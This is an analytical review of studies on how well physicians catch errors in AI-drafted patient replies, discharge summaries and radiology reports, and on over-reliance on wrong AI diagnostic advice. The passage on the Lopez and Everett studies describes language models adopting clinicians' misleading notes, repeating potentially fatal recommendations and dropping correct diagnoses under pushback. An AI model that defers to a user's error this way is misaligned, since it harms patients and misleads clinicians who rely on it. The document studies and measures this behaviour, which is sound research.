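According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error adequately. Only five dealt with the ketoacidosis. On average, a physician missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. One physician corrected all four faulty drafts, and each of the other 19 sent at least one reply with an error in it.

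For each faulty draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent the text unedited. Since 13 to 15 left the error in, between four and eight must have edited the draft but missed the error. A hospital that treats edits as proof of review would count those physicians as having checked the draft.

The participants had the patient's message beside the draft. Neither PcMED Project nor Medical Economics reports whether they could also open a chart with the patient's drugs, test results and earlier visits. A chart would probably have made little difference for the clot and the ketoacidosis, because the warning signs were in the message from the patient or parent. Physicians missed these two errors even though they had that message. A physician at level 1 would see only a generic reply about stomach viruses, with no symptoms to compare it with, and could hardly be expected to do better. However,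 a careful reader can spot the misspelt drug name at any level of access.

The figures are rough. If 5 of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The patients were fictitious, so the physicians could not draw on years of knowing them, and mistakes had no consequences. Physicians might catch fewer errors in a real inbox, because errors there may be rarer than four in 18 drafts and people tend to overlook rare targets. Biro's team suspected that even in the simulation, the many sound drafts had made the physicians less vigilant.

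PcMED Project reports that in a survey afterwards, 90% of participants agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Satisfaction surveys are a common way to evaluate such tools, but relying on one here would have given the opposite impression from the error count.

This experiment is also the basis for Fox and colleagues' remark that physicians catch omissions about as often as other errors. Four errors are weak evidence for that comparison. The omissions were also easy to check for, because the physician had to compare only a short reply with a single message. Checking a summary against hundreds of notes is much harder.

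### How drafts change the answer

A draft can influence a physician's reply even when it contains no outright mistake. In a 2023 experiment, Chen, Guevara and colleagues asked six radiation oncologists in Boston to answer questions from invented cancer patients (*The effect of using a large language model*, 2024). GPT-4 wrote the cases and questions, and an oncologist corrected them for realism. The physicians first wrote replies as they normally would. They then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send. Each physician handled 26 cases in each stage.

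The replies physicians wrote unaided averaged 34 words, compared with 169 for GPT-4's drafts and 160 for the edited drafts. Two other physicians classified the content of all the replies into ten categories, such as education, self-care advice and instructions to come in. By this measure, the edited drafts were indistinguishable from the unedited ones and clearly different from the replies physicians wrote unaided.

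The most important difference was that GPT-4's drafts included instructions to come in for assessment, urgently or otherwise, less often than the replies physicians wrote alone. The drafts also contained more explanation and more advice on managing at home. The edited replies resembled the drafts, so the physicians seem to have adopted the model's recommendations as well as its wording.

Agreement between physicians also rose. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.10 when they wrote alone and 0.52 when they edited drafts. The higher score isn't evidence of better replies, because physicians who start from the same draft will agree more whether the draft is right or wrong. Chen and colleagues do count greater consistency as a possible benefit, and a 34-word reply can leave a patient with unanswered questions.

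Of GPT-4's 100 drafts, 56 were assessed by two physicians and 44 by one, for a total of 156 assessments. In 11 of these, the physician saw a risk of severe harm if the draft went out unedited, and in one a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or conveyed the urgency badly, as in Biro's clot and ketoacidosis messages. The study doesn't report how many of these drafts the physicians corrected, so it gives no catch rate. Its evidence is about physicians' tendency to keep what a draft already contains. The 2023 version of GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might judge urgency better. There is less reason to expect that the tendency to keep a draft's content has disappeared, because it depends on the physician.

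In live use, physicians discard many drafts. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians saw the patient's message and the draft inside the record system, and could start from the draft or a blank page. They started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%), but in 302 of those they kept less than a tenth of it. The draft contributed substantially to the other 227, about a quarter of all replies, where the median word overlap between draft and reply was 86%.

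In one exchange, the physician changed the medical content of a draft that advised a patient with norovirus to wait until three weeks after the symptoms before sending in a stool sample. The physician recognized that the sample was for calprotectin, a marker of bowel inflammation, so told the patient to wait four weeks and added what would happen if the value came back high. These edits required knowing what the test was for.

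Drafts did not save these clinicians time. They took a median of 53 seconds to begin a reply when they used the draft, compared with 34 seconds when they started from a blank page, and the total time was about two and a half minutes either way. The extra reading time might mean that they were checking the draft, or it might equally be the time it takes to read a second text. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no list of faulty drafts.

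*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them before sending. This suggests that clinicians accept drafts unchanged less often in practice than in Biro's simulation. However, these studies usually measure message length and the number of characters changed, which don't show whether a physician corrected an error. A physician who rewrites the greeting but leaves a wrong dose changes more characters than one who corrects a single digit.

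### Hospital summaries edited with the record at hand

Replies to patients are short, but a discharge summary condenses days of notes, so the editor has to check it against a much larger source. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) gave ten resident physicians at NYU Langone Health generous access to the patient record. For each of 100 patients, a resident read the record, without the original discharge narrative, for ten minutes. The resident then had three minutes to improve each of two accounts of the hospital stay, one by a physician and one by Epic's summarization tool, without knowing which was which.

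| | Model's account | Physician's account |
|---|---|---|
| Average length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
| Average length after editing | 237 words | 207 words |
| Share of the text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Change in meaning, as measured by software | 2.4% | 4.9% |

Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing who had written them and after ten minutes with the record. Across 200 comparisons, they found the model's account more complete. They preferred the physician's account on false statements in 52 comparisons and the model's in 19, and saw no difference in 129. They rated the physician's account only slightly better in 43 of those 52, so most of the false statements were probably minor.

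Even after ten minutes of reading, residents handed over model-written accounts with somewhat more false statements than the physician-written ones. Many clinicians read for less time than that before they sign. But the senior physicians rated only the edited versions, so we can't tell whether the residents removed most of the false statements from the model's accounts or hardly any.

Small and colleagues take the smaller share of edits as a sign that the model's accounts were closer to the hospital's quality standard, and the ratings for completeness support this interpretation. But the remaining false statements suggest that residents also left in text that needed changing. Deference to a machine does not explain this well, because nobody told the residents which text came from one. They might have guessed, though, since the model's accounts were all of similar length and the physicians'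 varied widely. The residents may instead have let errors through because fluent, well-organized text looks finished, whoever wrote it.

The senior physicians traced many of the false statements to clumsy wording and events in the wrong order. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could not process a whole hospital stay at once, so it summarized its own summaries and mixed up dates. Newer models don't need this workaround, and Epic has since added citations to the notes. A wrong sequence, like slanted emphasis, is hard to notice without the patient record.

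Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, come closer to measuring how often physicians catch errors in drafts. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated record system. After an hour's break, they did the same cases again in a different order by editing drafts from a small model that the hospital runs on its own computers. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32 seconds.

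The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found a false statement in one, where the model had recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced did not. This 83% catch rate is far above Biro's, but it is based on one error and six readers, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 36%. The physicians had also recently written up the same patient themselves, so they could check the draft against a fresh memory of the case, which a physician in guidance-only review does not have.

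Six other drafts had omissions. To judge how serious these were, the researchers checked what physicians had written without the model and found that 21 of the 36 corresponding notes left out the same item. Song and colleagues infer that most of the missing items were unimportant, which is plausible, although hurried physicians can also leave out something important. The audit did not count how many physicians restored the missing items when editing the drafts, so the catch rate for omissions is unknown.

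Editing did not clearly improve the notes. Three senior emergency physicians, who didn't know how each version was produced, scored the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited ones for correctness (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5) and completeness (4.34 against 4.23). The edited versions were more concise. The raters agreed poorly on correctness, and they saw each draft six times, which may have influenced them. The differences in correctness and completeness disappeared when the researchers used only the first rating of each case. Still, a reviewer can remove correct information, and a catch rate does not measure such errors.

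As in Boston, the final text usually stayed close to the draft. Five of the six physicians' edited notes were closer in wording to the model's draft than to the notes they had written themselves. The sixth rewrote the drafts enough to remove this difference. An average over all reviewers can hide how widely they differ in how much they check.

### Why reports from the signing physicians miss the missed errors

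Apart from the Dutch one, the experiments so far used past or invented cases. Grolleau and colleagues at Stanford tested draft hospital-course summaries for current patients in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. Each night for ten weeks from August 2025, MedAgentBrief, a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a summary for every patient on a 24-bed ward and emailed it to the physician in charge. The eleven participating physicians could use, edit or ignore the summaries, and they had access to both the records and the patients.

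TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that an AI system produced 1,274 summaries for 384 discharges, and that physicians used its text in 57% of the final discharge documents. In feedback on 100 summaries, physicians reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two. They judged that, if sent out unedited, 88 of the summaries had no potential for harm, 11 had potential for mild harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm.

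Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the one summary rated moderate. It recorded that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already completed the nine-day treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent a different problem. A family doctor who read it might have thought the original infection still needed treatment. Two independent reviewers later concluded that the summary posed no risk.

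*AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) reports that many of the items missing from the summaries were events that happened after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes that the model read. A physician who relied on the text alone could not have known that the night's events were missing. Guidance should therefore show when the model last read the record and which sources it used.

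These figures appear reassuring, and the drafts may well have been good. But they cannot show how many errors the physicians missed. A physician can report an omission only after noticing it. The share of summaries with a reported omission is therefore

reported share = true share × probability that the physician notices

In the pilot, the left side of this equation was 25%. The true share was therefore 25% if physicians noticed every omission, 50% if they noticed half, and about 75% at Biro's catch rate of about a third. The Stanford physicians knew their patients, so they probably noticed more than a third, but the feedback can't show how many omissions they missed.

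The harm ratings have the same weakness in a worse form. An error that the physician notices usually does no harm, because the physician corrects it. The dangerous errors are the ones that look right to the physician who signs, who will then rate the summary as harmless. TechTarget quotes the paper as stating that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but that is true of any list of omissions that physicians identified. Because a physician's concern triggered the independent review, it can correct a physician who overestimates the harm in a summary but not one who overlooks it.

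Physicians also gave feedback more often on summaries they used (88 of 219) than on those they didn't (12 of 165). They may have discarded a summary because it was poor, in which case the worst drafts are underrepresented, or they may never have opened it.

The pilot contains a direct test of how well these physicians judged the tool's effect on their time, though not of how well they caught errors. About two thirds of them believed that it saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at more than 15 minutes a summary. The record system's logs showed reductions of up to 2.9 minutes, small enough to be due to chance. Editing a draft takes less effort than writing from scratch, and the physicians plausibly mistook the reduced effort for saved time (their average burnout score did fall). The researchers could check the physicians' impression of time against the logs, but they had no comparable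 record of missed errors.

Self-reports are still useful for learning what kinds of errors occur, and one example favours the tool. April Liang, a Stanford physician and an author of the study, often met patients with long stays shortly before they went home. One draft mentioned an anaemia that Liang had not been fully aware of. It was not central to the stay, but the patient's regular physician needed to know about it. Without the draft, the discharge summary might have omitted it.

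### Radiology drafts with the scan on the screen

Radiologists examine the scan when they edit a draft report, so their work is a favourable test of human review. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) ran a small pilot with one qualified radiologist and two residents. Each read 20 chest CT scans, half with a standard template describing a normal chest and half with a draft that listed findings. GPT-4 prepared the drafts from the original reports and inserted one to three errors in half the cases. Some errors were findings that the scan did not show, and others were omissions of real findings.

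An independent radiologist then counted clinically significant errors in the signed reports. Reports written with the drafts averaged 0.27 errors and those written with the template averaged 0.38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The planted errors at least did not make the final reports noticeably worse. Median reading time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with the drafts.

The pilot doesn't report how many planted errors survived, but its figures allow a rough estimate. An average of 0.27 errors per report over 30 reports means eight errors in total, and about 15 of the 30 drafts contained at least one planted error. If the independent radiologist would have counted every planted error as significant, the readers must have removed around half of them or more. The estimate doesn't hold if many were too trivial to count.

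The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was correct. A highlighted nodule that the draft invented prompts the radiologist to look for it on the scan, but nothing draws attention to a real nodule that the draft omits, because the line describing the lung as clear is not highlighted. The researchers did not report the two kinds of error separately. Three readers are too few to show that drafts are safe, and the researchers call for a larger trial with real AI drafts. Four of the seven researchers also worked part-time for a company that makes AI for radiology.

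### Comparing the studies

| Study | What the reviewers could see besides the draft | Planted errors? | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro's message study | The patient's message; access to a chart not reported | Yes, in 4 of 18 drafts | About 33% (25% to 35% for each error) |
| Chen and colleagues | A short invented case and the patient's message | No | Not measured |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | The patient's message, within the record system | No | Not measured |
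| Small and colleagues | The record for ten minutes, without the discharge narrative | No | Not measured |
| Song and colleagues | A simulated record of a case they had already written up | No | 5 of 6 physicians for the one false statement; unknown for omissions |
| Stanford pilot | The record and the patient | No | Cannot be calculated |
| Acosta and colleagues | The CT scan | Yes, in half the cases | Not reported |

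Only two rows contain a catch rate, and the gap between them is weak evidence of a difference between messages and discharge notes. The Seoul physicians had just dealt with the patient described in the draft, and the error they caught was a mention of a procedure that had never happened. Biro's physicians were reading about fictitious patients for the first time, and two of the four errors required them to suspect a serious illness that the draft did not mention. Both studies had few reviewers and few errors.

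None of the seven studies put physicians at level 1, since reviewers always had at least some of the source material and in several studies had all of it. For errors that show only by comparison with the source, the catch rates are therefore likely to be too high for guidance-only review. For errors visible in the text, such as the misspelt drug, the rates could be too high or too low, since a physician with nothing else to read might read the text more closely.

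The earlier worked example assumed that physicians catch 50% of visible errors, and 60% of hidden ones when they open the record. With Biro's rate of a third for both, and the other values unchanged, the errors remaining in 1,000 texts are as follows.

| | Earlier assumptions | Catch rate of one third |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance only | 80 | 87 |
| Record opened every time | 44 | 67 |

Opening the record still helps at the lower rate, but it removes 20 errors instead of 36. A hospital that moves from level 1 to level 4 and changes nothing else may gain less than it expects, because a physician with the record on the screen can still fail to compare it with the draft. The size of the shortfall depends on the catch rates of two groups of physicians who review the same faulty drafts, one with the record and one without it. None of these studies measured those rates.

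## Over-reliance on wrong diagnostic advice and ways to reduce it

Physicians who leave an error in a draft have usually just missed it, but wrong diagnostic advice can do more damage by leading them to give up a correct diagnosis. Researchers have measured this by giving physicians AI advice that is sometimes wrong, along with the written case, the images or a simulated patient to question. Participants could always check the advice against that source, and no trial had a group that saw only the advice, so the results describe what happens when checking is possible.

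### Wrong advice with the case at hand

Between June and August 2025, a team at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to write prompts and judge output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case as well as conventional resources. The researchers gave half of the physicians the original recommendations and planted errors in three of the six for the other half. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registry entry, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

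The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports the following results.

| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

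These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points on the reasoning score. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The errors could not have affected the rest, so the loss among those who consulted it may have been nearer 40 points.

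But some of this loss comes from lacking good advice rather than from over-reliance. The comparison group had good advice on the same cases, so a physician who spotted a planted error and then worked alone would also have scored lower than that group. Because the trial had no group working without AI, it cannot separate physicians who were misled from those who only lacked help.

An older American trial did include a baseline without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. Participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Some cases also included predictions from a standard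 AI model, and others included predictions from a model with a deliberate systematic bias. Half the participants also received image-based explanations of the predictions. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time.

| | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model thus made clinicians considerably less accurate than they were without it, although they had everything they needed to disagree with it. The explanations should have exposed the bias, since they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Adding the explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, which could easily be due to chance.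 The model was a predictor rather than a language model, and the trial ended in January 2023, when few clinicians had any experience with generative AI.

Wrong advice can also lead specialists to misread an image. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

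Physicians can also reach the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without seeing its advice, because misleading symptoms can lead both to the same error. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happened in 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctor could see its suggestions in only about half of them. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestion visible and in 38.8% with it hidden.

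The advice can account for only the 17-point difference, and with so few doctors even that may be due to chance (p = 0.09). Counting every match with a wrong suggestion as over-reliance would have overstated the problem more than threefold.

### What correct advice is worth

In the same consultations, the doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 62.3% of the time without AI and 74.6% with it. The cases were deliberately hard, the doctors had no other reference material, and one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, so the benefit in an ordinary clinic is probably smaller.

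A second trial from Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, found a larger gain. All 58 physicians who completed it had received AI training. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. An earlier American trial of 50 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found almost no gain. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent reviews that pool such trials. In these reviews, clinicians with a language model do better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis,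 but the gain varies greatly and many of the trials have a substantial risk of bias.

In both trials, the model alone did better than the physicians who had access to it, by 11.5 points in Pakistan. In the American trial, it also scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. Physicians must therefore have rejected, or never sought, much correct advice. A programme that only taught them to distrust AI would prevent some harm but would also lose some of the benefit of correct advice.

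Whether the advice helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. If good advice raises accuracy by g points and bad advice lowers it by h, the two effects cancel when the share of bad advice is

g / (g + h)

In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, advice without explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points when it came from the standard model and lowered it by 11.3 points when it came from the biased model. A hospital using that AI would have gained on average as long as the biased model produced less than about 20% of the predictions, which is 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3). With explanations, the limit is about 33%. The standard model also made mistakes, but its 2.9-point gain already allows for them. The calculation treats all diagnostic errors as equally harmful. If the AI fails mainly on dangerous conditions, such as a clot in the lung, the acceptable share is lower.

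### Would hiding the case make over-reliance worse?

Physicians would likely follow some kinds of wrong advice more often if they couldn't see the case. Which kinds depends on why physicians reject wrong advice now.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, then showed them an AI's answer and let them change their own. The physicians accepted correct advice more often than wrong advice. They switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and gave up a correct answer 35% of the time when the AI was wrong.

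Physicians can selectively reject wrong advice only if something distinguishes it from right advice. Suppose a model writes guidance on 1,000 patients, recommends the wrong diagnosis for 100 of them, and the wrong texts read exactly like the right ones. A physician who accepts every recommendation makes 100 mistakes. One who overrides one in five at random will, on average, override 20 wrong recommendations and 180 right ones. General suspicion therefore leads to more mistakes, and accepting every recommendation is the sensible policy for a physician who has to decide without further information.

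The example assumes that a reader can recognise the wrong advice only by checking it against the case. Hiding the case would make little difference to whether readers notice errors that are visible in the text itself, such as a treatment that no guideline supports.

The inference also assumes that physicians who have the case use it. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study could see the mammogram, but they still gave the correct rating only a fifth of the time when the suggestion was wrong, so hiding the image could not have made them much less accurate.

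Finally, physicians may behave differently when they know they can't check the advice. They might order a confirmatory test, telephone the ward or refuse to decide. The judges in the reading experiments described earlier did not simply believe the adviser, but they knew that the adviser might be arguing for a wrong answer. A busy physician has less reason to be suspicious.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Guidance-only review is an extreme case of output that is hard to verify, and is probably beyond the range that researchers have studied. Over-reliance at level 1 is likely to be higher than in these trials for plausible errors that only the record can expose, but nobody can estimate the difference from the existing data.

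### Recording a diagnosis before reading the advice

A simple way to reduce over-reliance is to have physicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier work on automation, reports that this works. Physicians have to think about the case before the AI's answer can influence them, and their own diagnosis gives them a reason to question the advice.

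Over-reliance can remain even when physicians answer before seeing the AI's advice. Every participant in the dermatology experiment did this, and accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the advice first, so they couldn't measure how many more correct answers physicians would have given up without this precaution. Some of the improvement in accuracy may also have come from looking at the question again.

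*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared consulting AI before answering with consulting it afterward. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. In the AI-first group, physicians gave the system the case and saw its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, they answered with conventional resources and then gave the system the case and their answers. In both groups, the system could also produce a table comparing the physician's view with its own.

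| | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only (first answers of the AI-second group) | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |

The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score most relevant to treatment.

This is no reason to stop having physicians record a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice. That precaution is meant to protect against wrong advice, but the researchers planted no errors, and the AI working alone scored higher on average than either group. When advice is mostly right, a procedure that makes physicians follow it more closely will raise their scores, so a trial like this can mainly measure how much the precaution lowers scores. Even here, some physicians did worse after seeing the AI's analysis.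 In the AI-second group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52.

At level 1 the physician has no case from which to form a first opinion, but a hospital could let the physician read something short before the guidance appears. In the example of the breathless patient, a physician who spent a minute on the triage note could write down "blood clot or pneumonia" because of the swollen calf. If the guidance then did not mention a clot, the physician would notice. This takes a minute per patient, far less than reading the whole record, but it protects only against errors related to the part the physician reads.

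### Keeping the physician's opinion away from the model

A physician's first diagnosis can lose its value if the model reads it. Everett and colleagues found that physicians' answers anchored the AI in the AI-second group, even though it was told to analyze the cases independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. A physician may take such agreement as confirmation when the model has only repeated the physician's own idea.

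Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model analysed a case alone, then again with notes from a simulated clinician and instructions to reach its own view. In one condition, the notes came from an expert and listed the correct diagnosis among several. In the other, they omitted the correct diagnosis and recommended steps an inexperienced clinician might suggest.

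The expert notes raised the share of the models' lists that contained the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Much of this gain may be copying, because the notes contained the answer. The misleading notes lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, with losses ranging from zero for one configuration of Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the recommendations that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, and the Gemini configuration repeated 11.1%. Newer models may be harder to mislead, but a hospital can't assume this without testing the model it intends to use.

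Patient records are full of earlier clinicians' opinions, which may influence the guidance a model writes from them. If the triage nurse writes "probable pneumonia", the model may give that diagnosis more weight than the findings justify. A physician at level 1 then receives what looks like an independent assessment and cannot see that it began as the nurse's guess. The experiment did not use hospital records, so the size of this effect is unknown.

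Lopez and colleagues tested several remedies:

- **Stating doubt.** The researchers added a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. For GPT-5 without extended reasoning, misleading notes had cut the share of lists with the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and the added doubt closed this gap. It also preserved the benefit of expert notes. But it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.
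- **Running the model many times.** The researchers ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged over all models, this cut the share of potentially fatal recommendations that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, and kept 73.1% of the helpful ones. A hospital would have to pay for 20 analyses per patient and accept the loss of some good advice.
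- **Asking the model first.** For models that readily agree with the user, the researchers advise getting the model's analysis before entering any opinion.

A physician can ask the model first and still record their own diagnosis before seeing its answer, provided that the software keeps the two apart. The physician can enter a diagnosis in a field that the model does not read while the model analyses the case. The software then shows both.

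A model that keeps its diagnosis when a clinician wrongly disagrees may also keep it when the clinician is right. In another test, a simulated clinician argued with the models about the diagnosis. GPT-5 kept a correct diagnosis against a wrong argument in 54.3% of runs with no extended reasoning and in 93.8% at a high reasoning setting. But when GPT-5 was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it changed its answer in 86.4% of runs with no extended reasoning and in 26.3% at the high setting. This matters at level 2, where the physician can correct the guidance only by questioning the model, because a model keeping its answer when challenged is weak evidence that the answer is right.

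### Explanations and citations

According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's reasoning is easier than solving the problem alone. This may be why the explanations failed in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. A highlighted patch of bone on an X-ray does not show the clinician why the AI predicted pneumonia, so the clinician has no reasoning to check.

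Written reasoning can be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. The other two formats did not clearly improve accuracy.

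The format also mattered when GPT-4 was wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time. With the ranked list, they gave its wrong first choice 63% of the time when the justification was sound and 80% when the justification was also wrong. MEDGELLAN's guidance resembles the ranked list because it grades the likely problems by confidence, so these figures should worry designers of such guidance.

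The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is limited, though. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases when it gave a list, and its diagnosis was wrong in only four when it reasoned step by step. These were not always the same cases. Because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, some of the 12.2-point difference came from better advice. In the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across all formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The radiologists also had the images, whereas a physician at level 1 can check whether the steps follow from one another but not whether the first step is true of the patient.

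Citations can increase over-reliance on wrong advice. In the dermatology experiment, the AI's answer came with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and the physicians rated whether each passage supported the answer. The table covers the 48 decisions in which the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong.

| Physician's view of the passages | Decisions | Physician gave up the correct answer |
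|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 23 | 15 (65%) |
| None supports it | 25 | 2 (8%) |

Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage on the right subject can make a wrong answer look proven. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly vary the quality of the citations, so some wrong answers may have been more tempting for reasons that also made the passages seem supportive.

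These citations were to medical literature and the source links discussed earlier lead to the patient's record, but the danger is similar. Guidance might recommend treatment for pneumonia and link to the radiologist's sentence about a faint shadow at the base of the right lung. The physician will find that sentence in the report, but a clot can cause the same shadow. A link can confirm a finding without showing that the diagnosis follows from it, so physicians need to ask what else would explain the finding.

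### A traffic light for each recommendation

The Lahore group designed another trial to test whether an on-screen warning reduces over-reliance. The registry entry, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), describes a planned trial of 50 physicians with at least ten hours of training. Each physician would diagnose six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contain planted errors. The control group would see only plain text, while the other group would also see two cues.

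The first cue is ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, shown above the recommendation to remind the physician that the model makes mistakes. The second is a coloured signal. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the colour:

- red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets;
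- orange if it is at or above that figure but below 100%;
- green if all three models are 100% confident.

If ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets is 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 80% average 88% and turn the signal red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 75% average 92%, so the physician sees orange even though one rating is much lower than the others. Showing the lowest rating as well would reveal such disagreements. GPT-5.1 is also a questionable choice of rater, because the registry entry gives ChatGPT-5.1 as an example of the models whose advice the trial concerns, and a model is likely to rate its own mistakes highly.

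For this reason, tests with planted errors probably make the signal look more accurate than it is. Researchers insert these errors into text that the model would not have written, so GPT-5.1 and the others have a good chance of detecting them. Real errors are statements that at least one model treated as correct, and models trained on similar data often treat the same statements as correct. The signal may therefore stay orange or green for many real errors, even if it turns red for most planted ones.

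The effect of a wrong signal depends on how physicians respond to its colours. Suppose, for illustration, that they reject 40% of wrong recommendations without a signal. With the signal, they become more careful at red and reject 70%, but relax at orange or green and reject only 20%.

| Wrong recommendations that turn red | Wrong recommendations that physicians reject (of 100) |
|---|---|
| 70% | 55 |
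| 40% | 40 |
| 20% | 30 |

On these assumptions, the signal does harm if it detects fewer than 40% of the errors. The designers anticipated the danger and kept a standard warning beside the green signal. Physicians see standard warnings all day, so this one may have little effect. A red signal on a correct recommendation can also do harm, because the physician may reject good advice.

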